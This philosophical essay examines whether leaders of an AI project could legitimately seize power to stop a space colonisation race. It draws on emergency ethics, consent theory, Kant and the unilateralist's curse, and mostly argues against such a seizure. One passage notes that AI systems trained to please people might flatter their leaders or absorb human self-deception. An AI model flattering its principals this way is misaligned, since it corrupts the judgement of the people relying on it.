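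Michael Walzer is stricter about the kind of danger, and says in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a supreme emergency exists only when a danger is both imminent and exceptionally terrible. His main example is Britain after the fall of France, when a Nazi victory looked close and Britain had little except bombers to attack Germany with. He thinks bombing German cities may have been defensible then, although it meant deliberately killing civilians. In his view, it stopped being defensible once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Britain had other ways to fight, but most of the bombing came after that.

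Walzer thinks the victims keep their rights during the emergency, and that leaders who override those rights bear guilt even if they had to act. At most, his argument would permit the project's leaders to disable the launch sites. He gives no reason to think that people who override rights in an emergency gain a right to govern by doing so.

### Mittiga on climate change

In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), the political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that an emergency can make authoritarian rule legitimate. He separates two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it protects its citizens and can go on doing so. It has contingent legitimacy if it also uses its power in ways they can accept. Today acceptance usually depends on democracy and basic rights, but it once depended on the ruler having the right religion or family line.

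In ordinary times a government can keep people safe while respecting democracy and rights. When it can't do both, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because nobody can have democracy or rights for long without it. He points to Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus during the American Civil War and to the restrictions of the COVID-19 pandemic. He thinks climate change might justify censoring disinformation, barring people with a history of climate denial from office, or overturning referendums against carbon taxes.

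Mittiga presents this as a warning. He wants governments to act early so that nobody needs such powers. He suggests that the powers should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and extend no further than the crisis requires. A government also could not claim them against a danger it is causing. He thinks Chile's government did this in 2019, when it answered protests over metro fares with martial law and curfews.

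Several replies dispute the facts. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* argues that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* reports that climate efforts vary among autocracies, depending on the combination of fossil fuel wealth and constraints on the executive. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, says that pro-carbon interests can capture policy in both autocracies and democracies. These replies make it harder to claim that giving up democracy is necessary, or that it would work, but they don't refute Mittiga's principle, since he treats the performance of authoritarian governments as an empirical question.

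Schmidt and Barrett doubt that good results can make rule legitimate. They say many theorists agree that a state can lose legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. They add that a perpetual state of emergency should worry anyone who cares about the distant future, because it could lock in bad values or totalitarian rule.

Mittiga's principle wouldn't easily cover a space race. Foundational legitimacy concerns the safety of a government's own citizens, and the AI project does not govern its rivals' citizens. Mittiga says concern for future generations may be emerging as a standard of legitimacy, but he classes it as contingent. An emergency can suspend contingent standards, so they can't also justify suspending democracy.

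### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the closest anyone has come to an emergency argument for a singleton. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The secret would eventually get out, and some people would use it to destroy cities.

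The vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

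A colonisation race most resembles what Bostrom calls a safe first strike. In that case, a new weapon lets whoever attacks first win safely, so each state has a reason to attack first, even though both would prefer that neither did. A strong enough global authority could solve this by banning the weapon and inspecting everyone. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency.

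He does not endorse a seizure, however. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only to have found one reason for stronger global governance and does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against. One of those is that a pernicious ideology or special interest might capture a world government and permanently end political progress.

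Bostrom's definition of devastation also excludes most of what a race would destroy. It covers events at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. A race could waste nearly every star within reach without causing either. He also mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, and a very destructive race might count under that one.

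But he used the first version because he wanted a danger bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. He suggests that people who value living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to something like a nuclear holocaust. It is much less clear that they would give up their sovereignty to save the Virgo Supercluster.

### Whether a colonisation race is an emergency

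Between them, these arguments suggest five conditions for emergency rule.

1. The danger is one of grave harm.
2. The danger is imminent.
3. No milder measure would avert it in time.
4. The ruler takes no more power than the danger requires.
5. The ruler gives up the power when the danger ends.

Suppose a race would destroy nine tenths of the Virgo Supercluster. Humanity would still have about 10¹² stars, and today it has one. It would be enormously richer than it is now, but it would also have suffered the greatest loss in history compared with what it could have had. Whether the race threatens grave harm depends on which comparison is right.

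Walzer and Mittiga have the first comparison in mind, since they write about people who stand to lose their lives or freedom. Mittiga explains the priority of safety with Aristotle's distinction between living and living well, and people alive today don't need distant galaxies to live.

The second comparison has some merit. Many people think that extinction would be far worse than the death of 99 per cent of humanity, mainly because of all the people who would then never exist, so they already count a forgone future as a catastrophe. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that Nozick's exception could be extended in the same way, to cover outcomes that it would be equally disastrous not to achieve. But extinction also kills everyone alive, which would make it an emergency even if the future counted for nothing. In a peaceful race, only the forgone lives could make the situation an emergency. If a large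 enough number of them could do that, the world would be in a constant emergency even in peaceful times, because Bostrom estimates that every second of delay forgoes 10²⁹ lives.

The leaders have a better argument if the stars belong to everyone in common. In that case, a group that burns them destroys other people's property, which is a harm even if the owners have never used it. But common owners normally have a say in how their property is protected, and the leaders propose to act without asking them.

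Mittiga distinguishes an emergency of effects, in which the damage has begun, from an emergency of action, in which the time to prevent it is running out. A race would be an emergency of action. The waste might take millions of years, but the last chance to prevent it comes before launch, which in the leaders' case is a year away. Such an emergency could count as imminent if the purpose of requiring imminence is to make people use other remedies while they still have time. But a forecast about the next million years is far less certain than the threat from a German army on the Channel coast.

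Bostrom argues that the world may need strong institutions before any particular danger is visible, because international agreements can take decades and a new danger might give only days of warning. That may be good advice for governments that build institutions by agreement, but using it to justify seizing power would remove the requirement that the danger be imminent.

The third condition depends mostly on evidence about treaties and other ways of preventing a race. Even in the invented case, where a full treaty would take ten years, the leaders would still have to show that they couldn't get a one-year pause, and then renew it, with rivals who knew that the project could disable their launch sites.

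Disabling the sites without casualties looks proportionate if the race would destroy most of what humanity could reach, but much less so if it would waste one per cent of it. Keeping them disabled is harder to defend, because even a narrow ban requires power that the leaders could use for almost anything.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. Wars and pandemics end, but the incentive to race lasts as long as some stars are unclaimed and more than one group can reach them, which could be billions of years. Mittiga notes that the threat of terrorism has sustained a continuous state of emergency in the United States since 2001, and the incentive to race would last far longer than that threat. The leaders come closest to meeting all five conditions if they hold the sites only until a treaty is ready. If the talks failed, they would have to let the race begin or extend their own term. In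 the Roman Republic, the Senate regularly reviewed a dictator's powers and decided whether to renew them, but no senate could refuse the project once it was able to disable any launch site on Earth.

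## The case that legitimate rule needs consent or a fair procedure

A Roman dictator at least took office under rules that Romans already accepted, whereas nobody has appointed the project's leaders. Many political philosophers think this matters more than how well the leaders would rule. These philosophers would deny that the leaders have a right to rule even if a race would destroy nine tenths of the cosmos humanity could reach, no treaty would come in time, and the leaders' authority would save nearly all of that cosmos and share it fairly.

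Schmidt and Barrett list the usual accounts of where such a right comes from: the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or a justification that all reasonable people could accept despite their different values. A sudden seizure of the launch sites has none of these. The leaders couldn't make up for this by promising more legitimate government in the far future, because most philosophers see legitimacy as a limit on what rulers may do now, not a good to maximize.

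### Consent and conquest

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people are naturally free and come under political power only by agreeing to it. In *Second Treatise of Government*, he holds that if people whom nobody has appointed start making laws, others have no duty to obey and may resist. In Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 16-19*, he compares conquest to demolishing a house, which may clear the ground for a new house but doesn't build one.

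Locke argues that even a conqueror in a just war gains power only over the people who took part in the injustice, whom he may make pay for the damage. He gains no power over their children, neighbours who stayed out of the war, or the soldiers who fought for him. Suppose that starting a race is a grave injustice and the leaders may use force to stop it. On Locke's view, they would gain power over the officials who ordered the launches, but not over the billions of people who had nothing to do with it, including the leaders' own fellow citizens. Nor would they gain power over anyone born later, and those people would be almost everyone subject to a ban that lasted as long as the stars.

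Once the leaders could disable any launch site, most governments would probably sign whatever treaty the leaders drafted. Locke says forced promises do not bind. He argues that someone who forces a promise from another person must release that person from it at once, just as someone who takes a horse by force must return it at once.

Consent theorists can accept the leaders' claims about astronomy and still deny that these give them a right to rule without consent. Estlund (2007) points out in *Democratic Authority* that even when a doctor knows which operation a patient needs, the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's agreement. Similarly, in Simmons's example, a firm that clears snow better than anyone else does not thereby gain a right to bill an unwilling neighbour.

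Hardly anyone has consented to any government, which is a problem for consent theory. Locke answered that people consent by enjoying a state's benefits. David Estlund, a political philosopher, objects that people could then consent without realising it, although the point of requiring consent is to let each person decide. Simmons accepts that most people have not consented and concludes that existing states are illegitimate. The project's leaders could argue that this puts them in the same position as the governments they would disarm, but they would still have no right to rule. People who find Simmons's conclusion too extreme have other reasons to object to the leaders.

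### Equality that people can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases the authority of democracy on equality. He starts from the claim that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this involves, and even honest people tend to see the common good in ways that suit their own lives and backgrounds. People must therefore be able to see that they are being treated as equals, even if the ruler already treats them equally by the ruler's own standards. When they disagree about nearly everything else, they can all still recognise an equal say in the decision as a form of equality. Someone who overrides a decision made this way puts his own judgement above everybody else's.

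On this view, being right doesn't make the leaders' rule legitimate, because the people they rule can't see that they are right. Consider a citizen of a rival state who thinks we have no reason to create happy people in distant galaxies. A perfect forecast of the race wouldn't change her mind, since she disagrees about what the galaxies are worth. As far as she can tell, a foreign laboratory has imposed its philosophy on her country and kept the power to decide who gets the resources of space.

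Christiano thinks a democracy loses its authority when it strips some citizens of their vote or their basic liberties, because it then publicly treats them as inferiors. The leaders can't easily use this exception, because a vote to colonize space as fast as possible, even if it is a terrible mistake, doesn't treat any living citizen as inferior to another.

A better reply is that there is no world democracy for the project to override. Christiano himself doubts that a world parliament would be fair, because people in different countries have very unequal stakes in most global decisions. He prefers fair negotiation between states that represent their citizens. If the two rivals are dictatorships, their citizens had no say in the launches anyway. That weakens the complaint on behalf of those governments, but their citizens would have no more say under the project.

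### Being correct and being the boss

Estlund doubts that fairness alone can give democracy its authority, because flipping a coin would also be fair, and much cheaper than an election. He thinks we prefer elections partly because we expect them to produce better decisions than a coin would. But if the quality of decisions matters, it may seem to follow that the people who know best should rule, and the project's leaders say they are those people.

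Estlund calls this inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). The inference needs a further premise, and Estlund's own is that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He doesn't fully list the views that fail to qualify, but he excludes crazy views, vicious views, and the view that one's own race has a right to rule the others. A view can qualify without being true, so even if the pope has a direct line to God, it doesn't follow that a Catholic government may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

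The leaders' claim to know best would have to be acceptable to people who hold person-affecting views, to religious people who think humanity belongs on Earth, and to an astronomer who agrees with every number in the leaders' forecast but suspects their motives. None of these people is crazy or vicious. All of them might accept some limit on burning stars and still reject the project's authority to set it.

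Of Estlund's examples, the jury is closest to the case of someone who seizes power and is right. Suppose a properly run trial acquits a guilty man. A vigilante who then punishes him is right about his guilt but still acts wrongly. The verdict binds the vigilante because such trials tend to get things right and every qualified point of view can accept them. But the example assumes that a decent court has heard the case, and no court has heard the case for or against a colonisation race. So although Estlund gives the leaders' rivals good grounds for refusing to take orders, he doesn't supply a verdict that the leaders would be defying.

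In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answers that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason, when it is true, than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that general acceptability is close to a circular defence of democracy. His suspicion has some force, because a great deal depends on who decides which views are disqualified. If the leaders could disqualify everyone who gives no weight to possible people, their claim would be much stronger. But they would have to put many careful philosophers, and probably most of the public, in the same category as racists.

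Other arguments against the leaders don't rely on Estlund's requirement. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that political decisions often concern complex matters on which nobody has robust enough expertise. Schmidt and Barrett similarly suggest that supposed experts on the distant future may be hardly better than anyone else. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority has to make up for the unreliability of the people who obey, and that it fails to do so if obeying brings back much the same problem. A foreign ministry that can't judge a forecast about the next million years would also struggle to judge whether the project's forecasters are honest. These arguments are less ambitious than Estlund's because they depend on how much people know, so they wouldn't apply to a leader with proof that everyone could check.

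### Kant on forcing states under common law

Immanuel Kant thinks people who live next to each other without common laws and courts wrong each other just by being there, because each has only his own judgement about what is right and nobody's rights are secure. He concludes that anyone may force a neighbour, without his consent, either to join him under common laws or to go away. Independent states also have no court above them, so Kant's argument might seem to let them force each other into a world state.

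Some of Kant's followers think he should have accepted a world government imposed by force. The philosopher Thomas Carson argued that a world government would not require every nation's agreement, because the great powers could unite and compel the rest. Kant held a similar view in the 1780s but later gave it up. Pauline Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* explains why. Kant thinks even a despotic state is an improvement for people living without law, because they have no legal order to lose and the state can reform later. But states already have laws and courts, so a world state created by the strongest power might destroy rights their citizens had already secured.

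On Kleingeld's reading, this risk is only part of Kant's objection. He also would not let a group of free republics conquer dictatorships and bring them into a federation, even though the conquered people would gain rights. In Kant's ideal, a state is a union of people who give themselves laws, and outsiders who force it into a larger union take a decision that belongs to those people. They may want to be rid of their despot without wanting to join this particular federation. Kleingeld mentions revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States as powers that tried and failed to impose their own kind of republic or democracy on others.

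Kant still thinks reason eventually requires a world republic. In his view, states have a duty to join a voluntary league that settles disputes, and as they become freer and agree on more principles, they may choose to put themselves under common laws. The project's leaders could reply that their rivals will launch in a year, while Kant's process might take centuries and includes nothing to stop a launch in the meantime.

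Scholars disagree about Kant's reasons. Bernstein (2014), in *The Rights of States, the Rule of Law, and Coercion*, agrees that Kant opposed war as a means to peace but rejects Kleingeld's view that his objection is to paternalism. Mikalsen (2010) reports that Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka read Kant as allowing states to use force on one another here. But even on that reading, the leaders would have to bring everyone, including themselves, under public law. Kant calls a government despotic when the same ruler makes the laws and carries them out. By this definition, a project that both wrote and enforced the launch rules would be despotic, even if every rule was excellent.

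Kant also warned about the size of a universal monarchy, in which one power has absorbed all the others. As its territory grows, he says, its laws lose their force, and a "soulless despotism" destroys what is good in people and finally collapses into anarchy. Kleingeld takes him to be objecting to a single imperial power that absorbs its neighbours. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that he feared any single world state, however it began. A ruler with rivals has to leave people some freedom because he needs their trade and industry to keep up, but a world ruler would have no rivals. The affairs of a world state would also be so remote from ordinary life that people would stop arguing about them in public, and Kant relied on public argument to make rulers reform.

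Both of Fang's points apply more strongly in space. The project would have removed its only rivals, and a settler a thousand light years away who objected to a decision would wait at least two thousand years for an answer.

Tännsjö replies to Kant in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*. He grants that some laws may well grow weaker as a government's territory grows, but says a world government can leave those matters alone. He thinks Kant is "simply and flat-earthly wrong" about problems that can be solved only at the global level. He also finds it obscene to reject on principle something that might save humanity. In a later seminar abstract, Tännsjö adds that a global despotism need not threaten national democracies, though it would take away their sovereignty.

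This is a fair answer to the worry about weak laws, and a narrow launch ban fits it well. But it doesn't answer Kant, who on Kleingeld's reading thinks the citizens of each country should decide whether to give up that sovereignty. The charge of obscenity is persuasive only where humanity's survival is at stake, and a peaceful race wouldn't threaten it.

One part of Kant's argument could still help the leaders, because nobody has a legal order to lose beyond the solar system. Settlers who left all existing states behind and landed next to each other around a distant star would be like Kant's lawless neighbours, and any of them might be justified in forcing the others to accept common laws. Even there, each could move away instead, since space has plenty of room. But the launch sites are on Earth, in states that already have laws.

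### Standards for institutions above the state

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization that is less demanding than world democracy or the consent of every person. Under their standard, a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, but not of dictatorships, which can't claim to speak for their citizens. The institution must also refrain from serious injustice, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and do roughly what it claims to do. It must give outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions, and let them challenge the terms on which it is held accountable.

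Leaders who are right about the race would pass the test of comparative benefit, and if they governed honestly they might pass most of the other tests, but they would fail on consent. They could also have trouble with openness, because the project keeps its lead through secrecy, and outsiders who can't examine its systems can't tell whether it has kept its promises. Still, consent from the world's democracies is much easier to get than a treaty among all states, and leaders who haven't asked for it can hardly claim that legitimacy was unattainable.

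*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), an earlier paper by the same authors, considers preventive attacks on dangerous states. It proposes that a state that wants to attack first should have to present its evidence to an international body, then answer to an impartial inquiry afterwards, with penalties if its claims turn out to be false. If the Security Council failed to act, a coalition of democracies could authorise the attack instead. This would let the project's leaders act within a year without being judges in their own case.

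### Boundaries between people with different values

The objections so far have been about political authority. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, starts from how people with different values should treat one another, whoever governs. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything in the universe, including people, into paperclips. Many people think the problem with such an AI is its goal. Carlsmith thinks it also lacks respect for the boundaries of others, as does a utilitarian who would turn everyone's atoms into optimal pleasure.

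Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who love making paperclips. They work hard, trade honestly and have large families, and eventually they own most of what there is to own. Everyone else lives safely and has ample room, but the group turns most of the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from murder or invasion and doesn't justify the same violence in response. He says distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, so a dispute about them is more like two countries racing to settle empty land than like one country invading another.

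On this account, a rival who launches probes is a competitor, and a project that disables them is the aggressor, even if it would use the stars better. Carlsmith adds a practical reason for drawing the line here, which is that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for violence, the more violence there will be, unless everyone ends up with the same values.

But unlike the paperclip makers, who put the galaxies to some use, racers burn them to get ahead of each other. Carlsmith allows people to cross a boundary to stop worse violations inside it, such as child abuse or genocide, and he says it is hard to settle when something comes to belong to someone. The leaders could claim to be defending boundaries if the probes would attack other settlers. Burning the stars might also count as a violation if they already belong to everyone. Carlsmith's argument is strongest against a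 seizure meant to stop others from enjoying the stars in ways the leaders find worthless.

Respect for boundaries also doesn't guarantee a good future, as Carlsmith says. A world might respect everyone's property and still lose all love and joy, so people who care about love and joy need enough power to preserve them. The leaders may seek that power through trade and persuasion, for instance by offering rivals a share in the project's technology in return for a slower pace.

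### People who do not exist yet

The best reply to all these arguments is that it seems odd to call a procedure fair if it excludes almost everyone with a stake in the result. Future people can't vote on whether to race or sign a treaty, and even on Bostrom's lower estimate, there could be more than ten trillion of them for each person now alive.

Schmidt and Barrett discuss two principles about whom a democracy should include. One gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the other to everyone subject to it. Both seem to include future people, though each is hard to apply to them. Under the first principle, it's unclear whose interests to count, because a decision to race would change who will ever live. Under the second, the political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments don't rule future people, because future people can repeal the laws we make.

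Beckman's argument could not be used to defend a permanent launch authority. If nobody could ever remove it, people born in a million years would be as subject to it as people are now, and it would owe them a justification too. A race, by contrast, would affect those people enormously without giving them orders. Anyone who defends the seizure for the sake of future people therefore has to explain why they would prefer a ruler they can't remove to having fewer stars. Some of them might, but they can't be consulted now.

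The exclusion of future people also does not give the leaders a right to speak for them, because no future person chose them. A parliament could reserve seats for members who represent later generations, and opponents could argue with those members and replace them. The project would instead make itself the trustee for all future people without answering to any of them, and to do so it would deny eight billion living people a say.

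People today may also be more willing to protect the future than the leaders suppose. Schmidt and Barrett cite a survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter in which most lawyers and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. They also mention an index that shows a strong correlation between democracy and concern for later generations. This correlation is weak evidence, because democracies tend to be richer, and concern about climate or debt in fifty years is very different from concern about galaxies. But these findings count against the assumption that voters would never agree to a launch limit.

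### Governments that began with force

David Hume made the classic historical objection to consent theory in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), arguing that almost every government on record began with usurpation or conquest. Even in the English revolution of 1688, which Locke's admirers regarded as a triumph of consent, he wrote that a majority of about seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. Tännsjö accepts that no state has ever come about without violence and concludes that a world state will have to start the same way. Fang notes that Kant also conceded that civil society usually began with violence. If force at the beginning doesn't make France or Japan illegitimate today, the leaders of an imposed world authority may argue that it shouldn't make their rule illegitimate either.

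Hume's history weakens the claim that ordinary governments rest on an original agreement. But it helps the leaders less than they might hope, because Hume didn't think conquest gives a ruler a right to obedience. He thought we should obey governments because society could not survive without them, and that time and habit settle which government we should obey. A new launch authority would have neither time nor habit behind it, and societies have so far survived without one.

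For Christiano and Estlund, a government's legitimacy depends little on how it began. On their views, a British law has authority because today's voters can take part in making it and can change it, and the Norman Conquest has no bearing on that. A government that began with force can become legitimate once a fair procedure replaces the conquerors' will. Leaders who imposed a world authority would therefore lack legitimacy only until they let other people take over the decisions.

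In the past, rulers have often given up power because they feared rebellion, defeat by other states, or the loss of subjects who could move elsewhere. A world authority would remove much of that pressure. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* lists the loss of emigration among the main dangers of world government. Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to his government by staying in the country. He thought we might as well say that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep, and would drown if he left, consents to the captain's rule by staying on board. People under the project's authority would be in the same position, because they would have nowhere else to go.

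### Consent that people would give, or might give later

The leaders could say that everyone would agree to their plan after thinking it over. We accept this reasoning when a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger, because the patient can't speak, but the rival governments are able to answer and are saying no. Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and whatever force it has must come from the reasons people would have for signing. Evenly matched racers have good reasons to sign up to a launch limit, but it's much less clear that they have good reasons to accept the project as the limit's permanent and unsupervised enforcer.

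Estlund offers the leaders a more promising version. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he argues that if it would be morally wrong for someone to refuse consent to an authority, she can come under it just as if she had consented. He calls this normative consent. If we had no other criminal courts and someone offered us a fair system of jury trials, we would be wrong to refuse it, so it would have authority over us anyway. A state might likewise be wrong to reject a fair body that limits launches, and it would then have a duty to obey even if it refused.

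Estlund limits normative consent in ways that exclude most of what the leaders want. He applies it to authority, meaning the power to create duties, and doesn't think it plausible for coercion or other invasive acts, so it couldn't permit the attack on the launch sites. He also restricts it to arrangements whose merits every qualified point of view can recognise. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent can't establish political authority, and that if it could, it would bind people to whatever procedure solves the moral problem best, which needn't be a democratic one. That would suit the leaders, but a state doesn't seem to do anything wrong by refusing to give one laboratory unlimited power over the sky if it has no way of knowing that the laboratory is trustworthy, even if it is.

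Consent might also come afterwards. Locke allows for this when he says a usurper has no title until the people "are both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented". In his discussion of conquest, he says people have this liberty only if they are free to choose their government and governors, or at least live under standing laws that they or their representatives have freely accepted. In the case of the launch sites, a vote would count only if a "no" would take effect. Voters would need to hear from the project's opponents, and someone outside the project would have to count the votes. Voters would also need more than two options, since many would accept permanent rule by the project out of fear if the only alternative were an immediate race.

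The leaders would find the first of these conditions the hardest. As long as they can disable any launch site on Earth, a vote against them takes effect only if they allow it. For the world to be able to refuse, they would have to hand over control of the sites before the vote to a body they couldn't overrule. They would also have to accept that the world might choose to race, because leaders who would step in to prevent that result haven't asked for consent.

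People's acceptance of a justification for a ruler's power also doesn't support that power if the ruler produced the acceptance. Bernard Williams called this the critical theory principle. Propaganda and censorship are the obvious cases, but a launch authority could shape opinion without lying. It would decide who may leave the solar system, so after a few thousand years most voters might descend from people it had picked. They might sincerely adore it, but their approval would mostly reflect that selection.

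Future people's gratitude is not evidence that the leaders chose well, because the leaders can expect it whatever they do. People who would not have existed without the seizure would have every reason to be glad of it. If the race went ahead instead, different people would exist, and they would be glad of the race for the same reason.

If people later freely ratified the authority, it would have a right to rule from then on, but this would not show that its leaders had been entitled to impose it. The people they had wronged could still forgive them.

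### What an illegitimate ruler would owe

Simmons's distinction between justification and legitimacy lets a proceduralist say that the leaders were right to disable the sites but have no right to rule. Estlund's definitions allow a similar answer. He calls enforcement legitimate when the process behind it makes it permissible, so if only the size of the danger made the seizure permissible, it would not be legitimate in his sense. Strict consent theorists might deny that the seizure was permissible, but proceduralists who allow exceptions to rights to prevent losses of this kind could accept that it was.

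In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Nearly everyone thinks he may do this but owes the owner for the furniture. A justified wrong of this kind may create similar obligations for the project. It would owe the rival states for their launch sites and for the years they lost. It would owe everyone an account of its evidence and, following Buchanan and Keohane, an inquiry it didn't control. It would have to leave the stars unallocated, because preventing a race doesn't require deciding who gets them. It would also have to start handing over control at once, just as the hiker can't move into the cabin even if he would look after it better than the owner does.

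The leaders would also have to treat resistance differently from crime. Suppose engineers in a rival state secretly rebuild a launch site. If the leaders have no right to obedience, the engineers do no wrong merely by disobeying them. Rebuilding the site may still be wrong if what the engineers plan to launch would start a ruinous race, and the leaders might then be justified in disabling the new site as well. But the leaders would have no authority to try the engineers for breaking the project's law.

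## The case for refusing to seize power even if only outcomes matter

If only outcomes matter, the project's leaders can set aside whether anyone has a duty to obey them and ask whether disabling the launch sites would leave the future better than holding back. Some writers who reason from outcomes still think the leaders should hold back. They argue that people who conclude they ought to take power are likely to be wrong, and that planning to take it makes the world more dangerous even if nobody carries out the plan.

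### Why the leaders' conviction is weak evidence

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, traces the problem to evolution. He thinks a typical revolutionary sincerely believes he is morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, but power corrupts him too once he wins. The revolutionary never planned this. The pattern survived because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. His sincerity is therefore weak evidence of how he will rule.

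Yudkowsky compares the human mind to corrupted hardware. If our minds are biased in our favour when we weigh up options, taking power will seem righteous whether or not it is, and we will take that impression for fact. He proposes a rule that one should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He deliberately includes seizures that really would be beneficial, because if the rule covered only those that seem beneficial, people would answer that theirs really is. He defends the rule because he thinks people who follow it will produce better results than people who judge each case for themselves, whereas believers in side constraints hold such rules for their own sake.

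Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand groups each get a chance to seize power, and that doing so would make the future better in 50 cases. In 45 of those cases, the group recognises this. In the other 950 cases the seizure would do harm, but 285 of the groups (30 per cent) convince themselves that it would help. Altogether, 330 groups conclude that they should take power, and 45 of them are right. A group that knows only that it has reached this conclusion should put its chance of being right at about 14 per cent.

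The leaders can do the same calculation with odds. The odds that they are right start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A group is three times as likely to reach the conclusion when it is true as when it is false, so reaching it raises the odds to 3 to 19. Feeling sure doesn't raise them further if mistaken groups feel just as sure. The leaders need evidence that mistaken groups would rarely have. Suppose they show their forecasts to reviewers from a rival state, who would have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing if the leaders were right and a 10 per cent chance if the leaders were wrong. Agreement would multiply the odds by eight, to 24 to 19, which is about a 56 per cent chance that the leaders are right.

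If a seizure of power has a 14 per cent chance of being good, those planning it should act only if a good seizure would gain more than six times what a bad one would lose. The size of the cosmos cancels out here too, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

The result depends heavily on how often people deceive themselves. If only one per cent of the groups in the bad cases deceived themselves, more than four in five of the groups that decided to take power would be right. Evidence from experiments and history is needed to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

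The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Hinge of History*, a 2021 column, that once people treat humanity's survival as their overriding concern, present problems seem almost insignificant. Almost anything that helps us last long enough to spread beyond Earth can then seem justified. Marx's vision of communism, he wrote, gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and Hitler appealed to a thousand-year Reich. Singer didn't accuse anyone writing about the far future today of wanting atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx hadn't foreseen that a regime would rule by terror in his name.

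Singer's examples don't show that the far future matters less than Bostrom thinks, because people can misuse a true claim. But 10²³ future lives support every would-be ruler's case equally, so being moved by that number is no evidence that a leader is the right person to act on it.

Yudkowsky would exempt some AI systems from his rule. He regards corruption by power as a specific biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in a well-designed AI. The leaders might therefore ask their AI whether to disable the sites. But today's AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, and developers train them partly to give answers that people like. Such a system could pick up human self-deception or simply flatter the leaders.

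### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful seizures can be likely even if nobody is biased. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016) considers situations in which any one of several actors can do something that affects everybody. All of them want the common good, and each honestly estimates the act's value, some too high and some too low. A harmful act will happen if even one actor overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

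If each of n independent actors has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful act good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that seizing power would do good, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40 per cent for ten actors and 64 per cent for twenty. The average of the twenty actors' estimates would probably give the right answer, but the actor with the highest estimate can go ahead alone. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the goods are worth.

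In one of the paper's invented cases, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead. The paper also gives a real case from Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt and to remind him of home, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

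The curse may apply even if the leaders can show that nobody else is able to disable the launch sites, so that n is one. More doubtful groups may have dropped out earlier, since, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who think an act is a bad idea may stop developing the means to do it. The project may be the only group able to attack every launch site on Earth because it was the most optimistic about the value of having that ability.

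The paper proposes a principle of conformity, under which actors in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can follow it in several ways.

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides.
- Each actor can correct its own estimate by supposing that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four for an estimate above 1, where 1 is the size of a typical error.
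- Each actor can keep its opinion but leave the decision to the group, by obeying existing laws, holding a vote, or acting only if it thinks a majority would approve.

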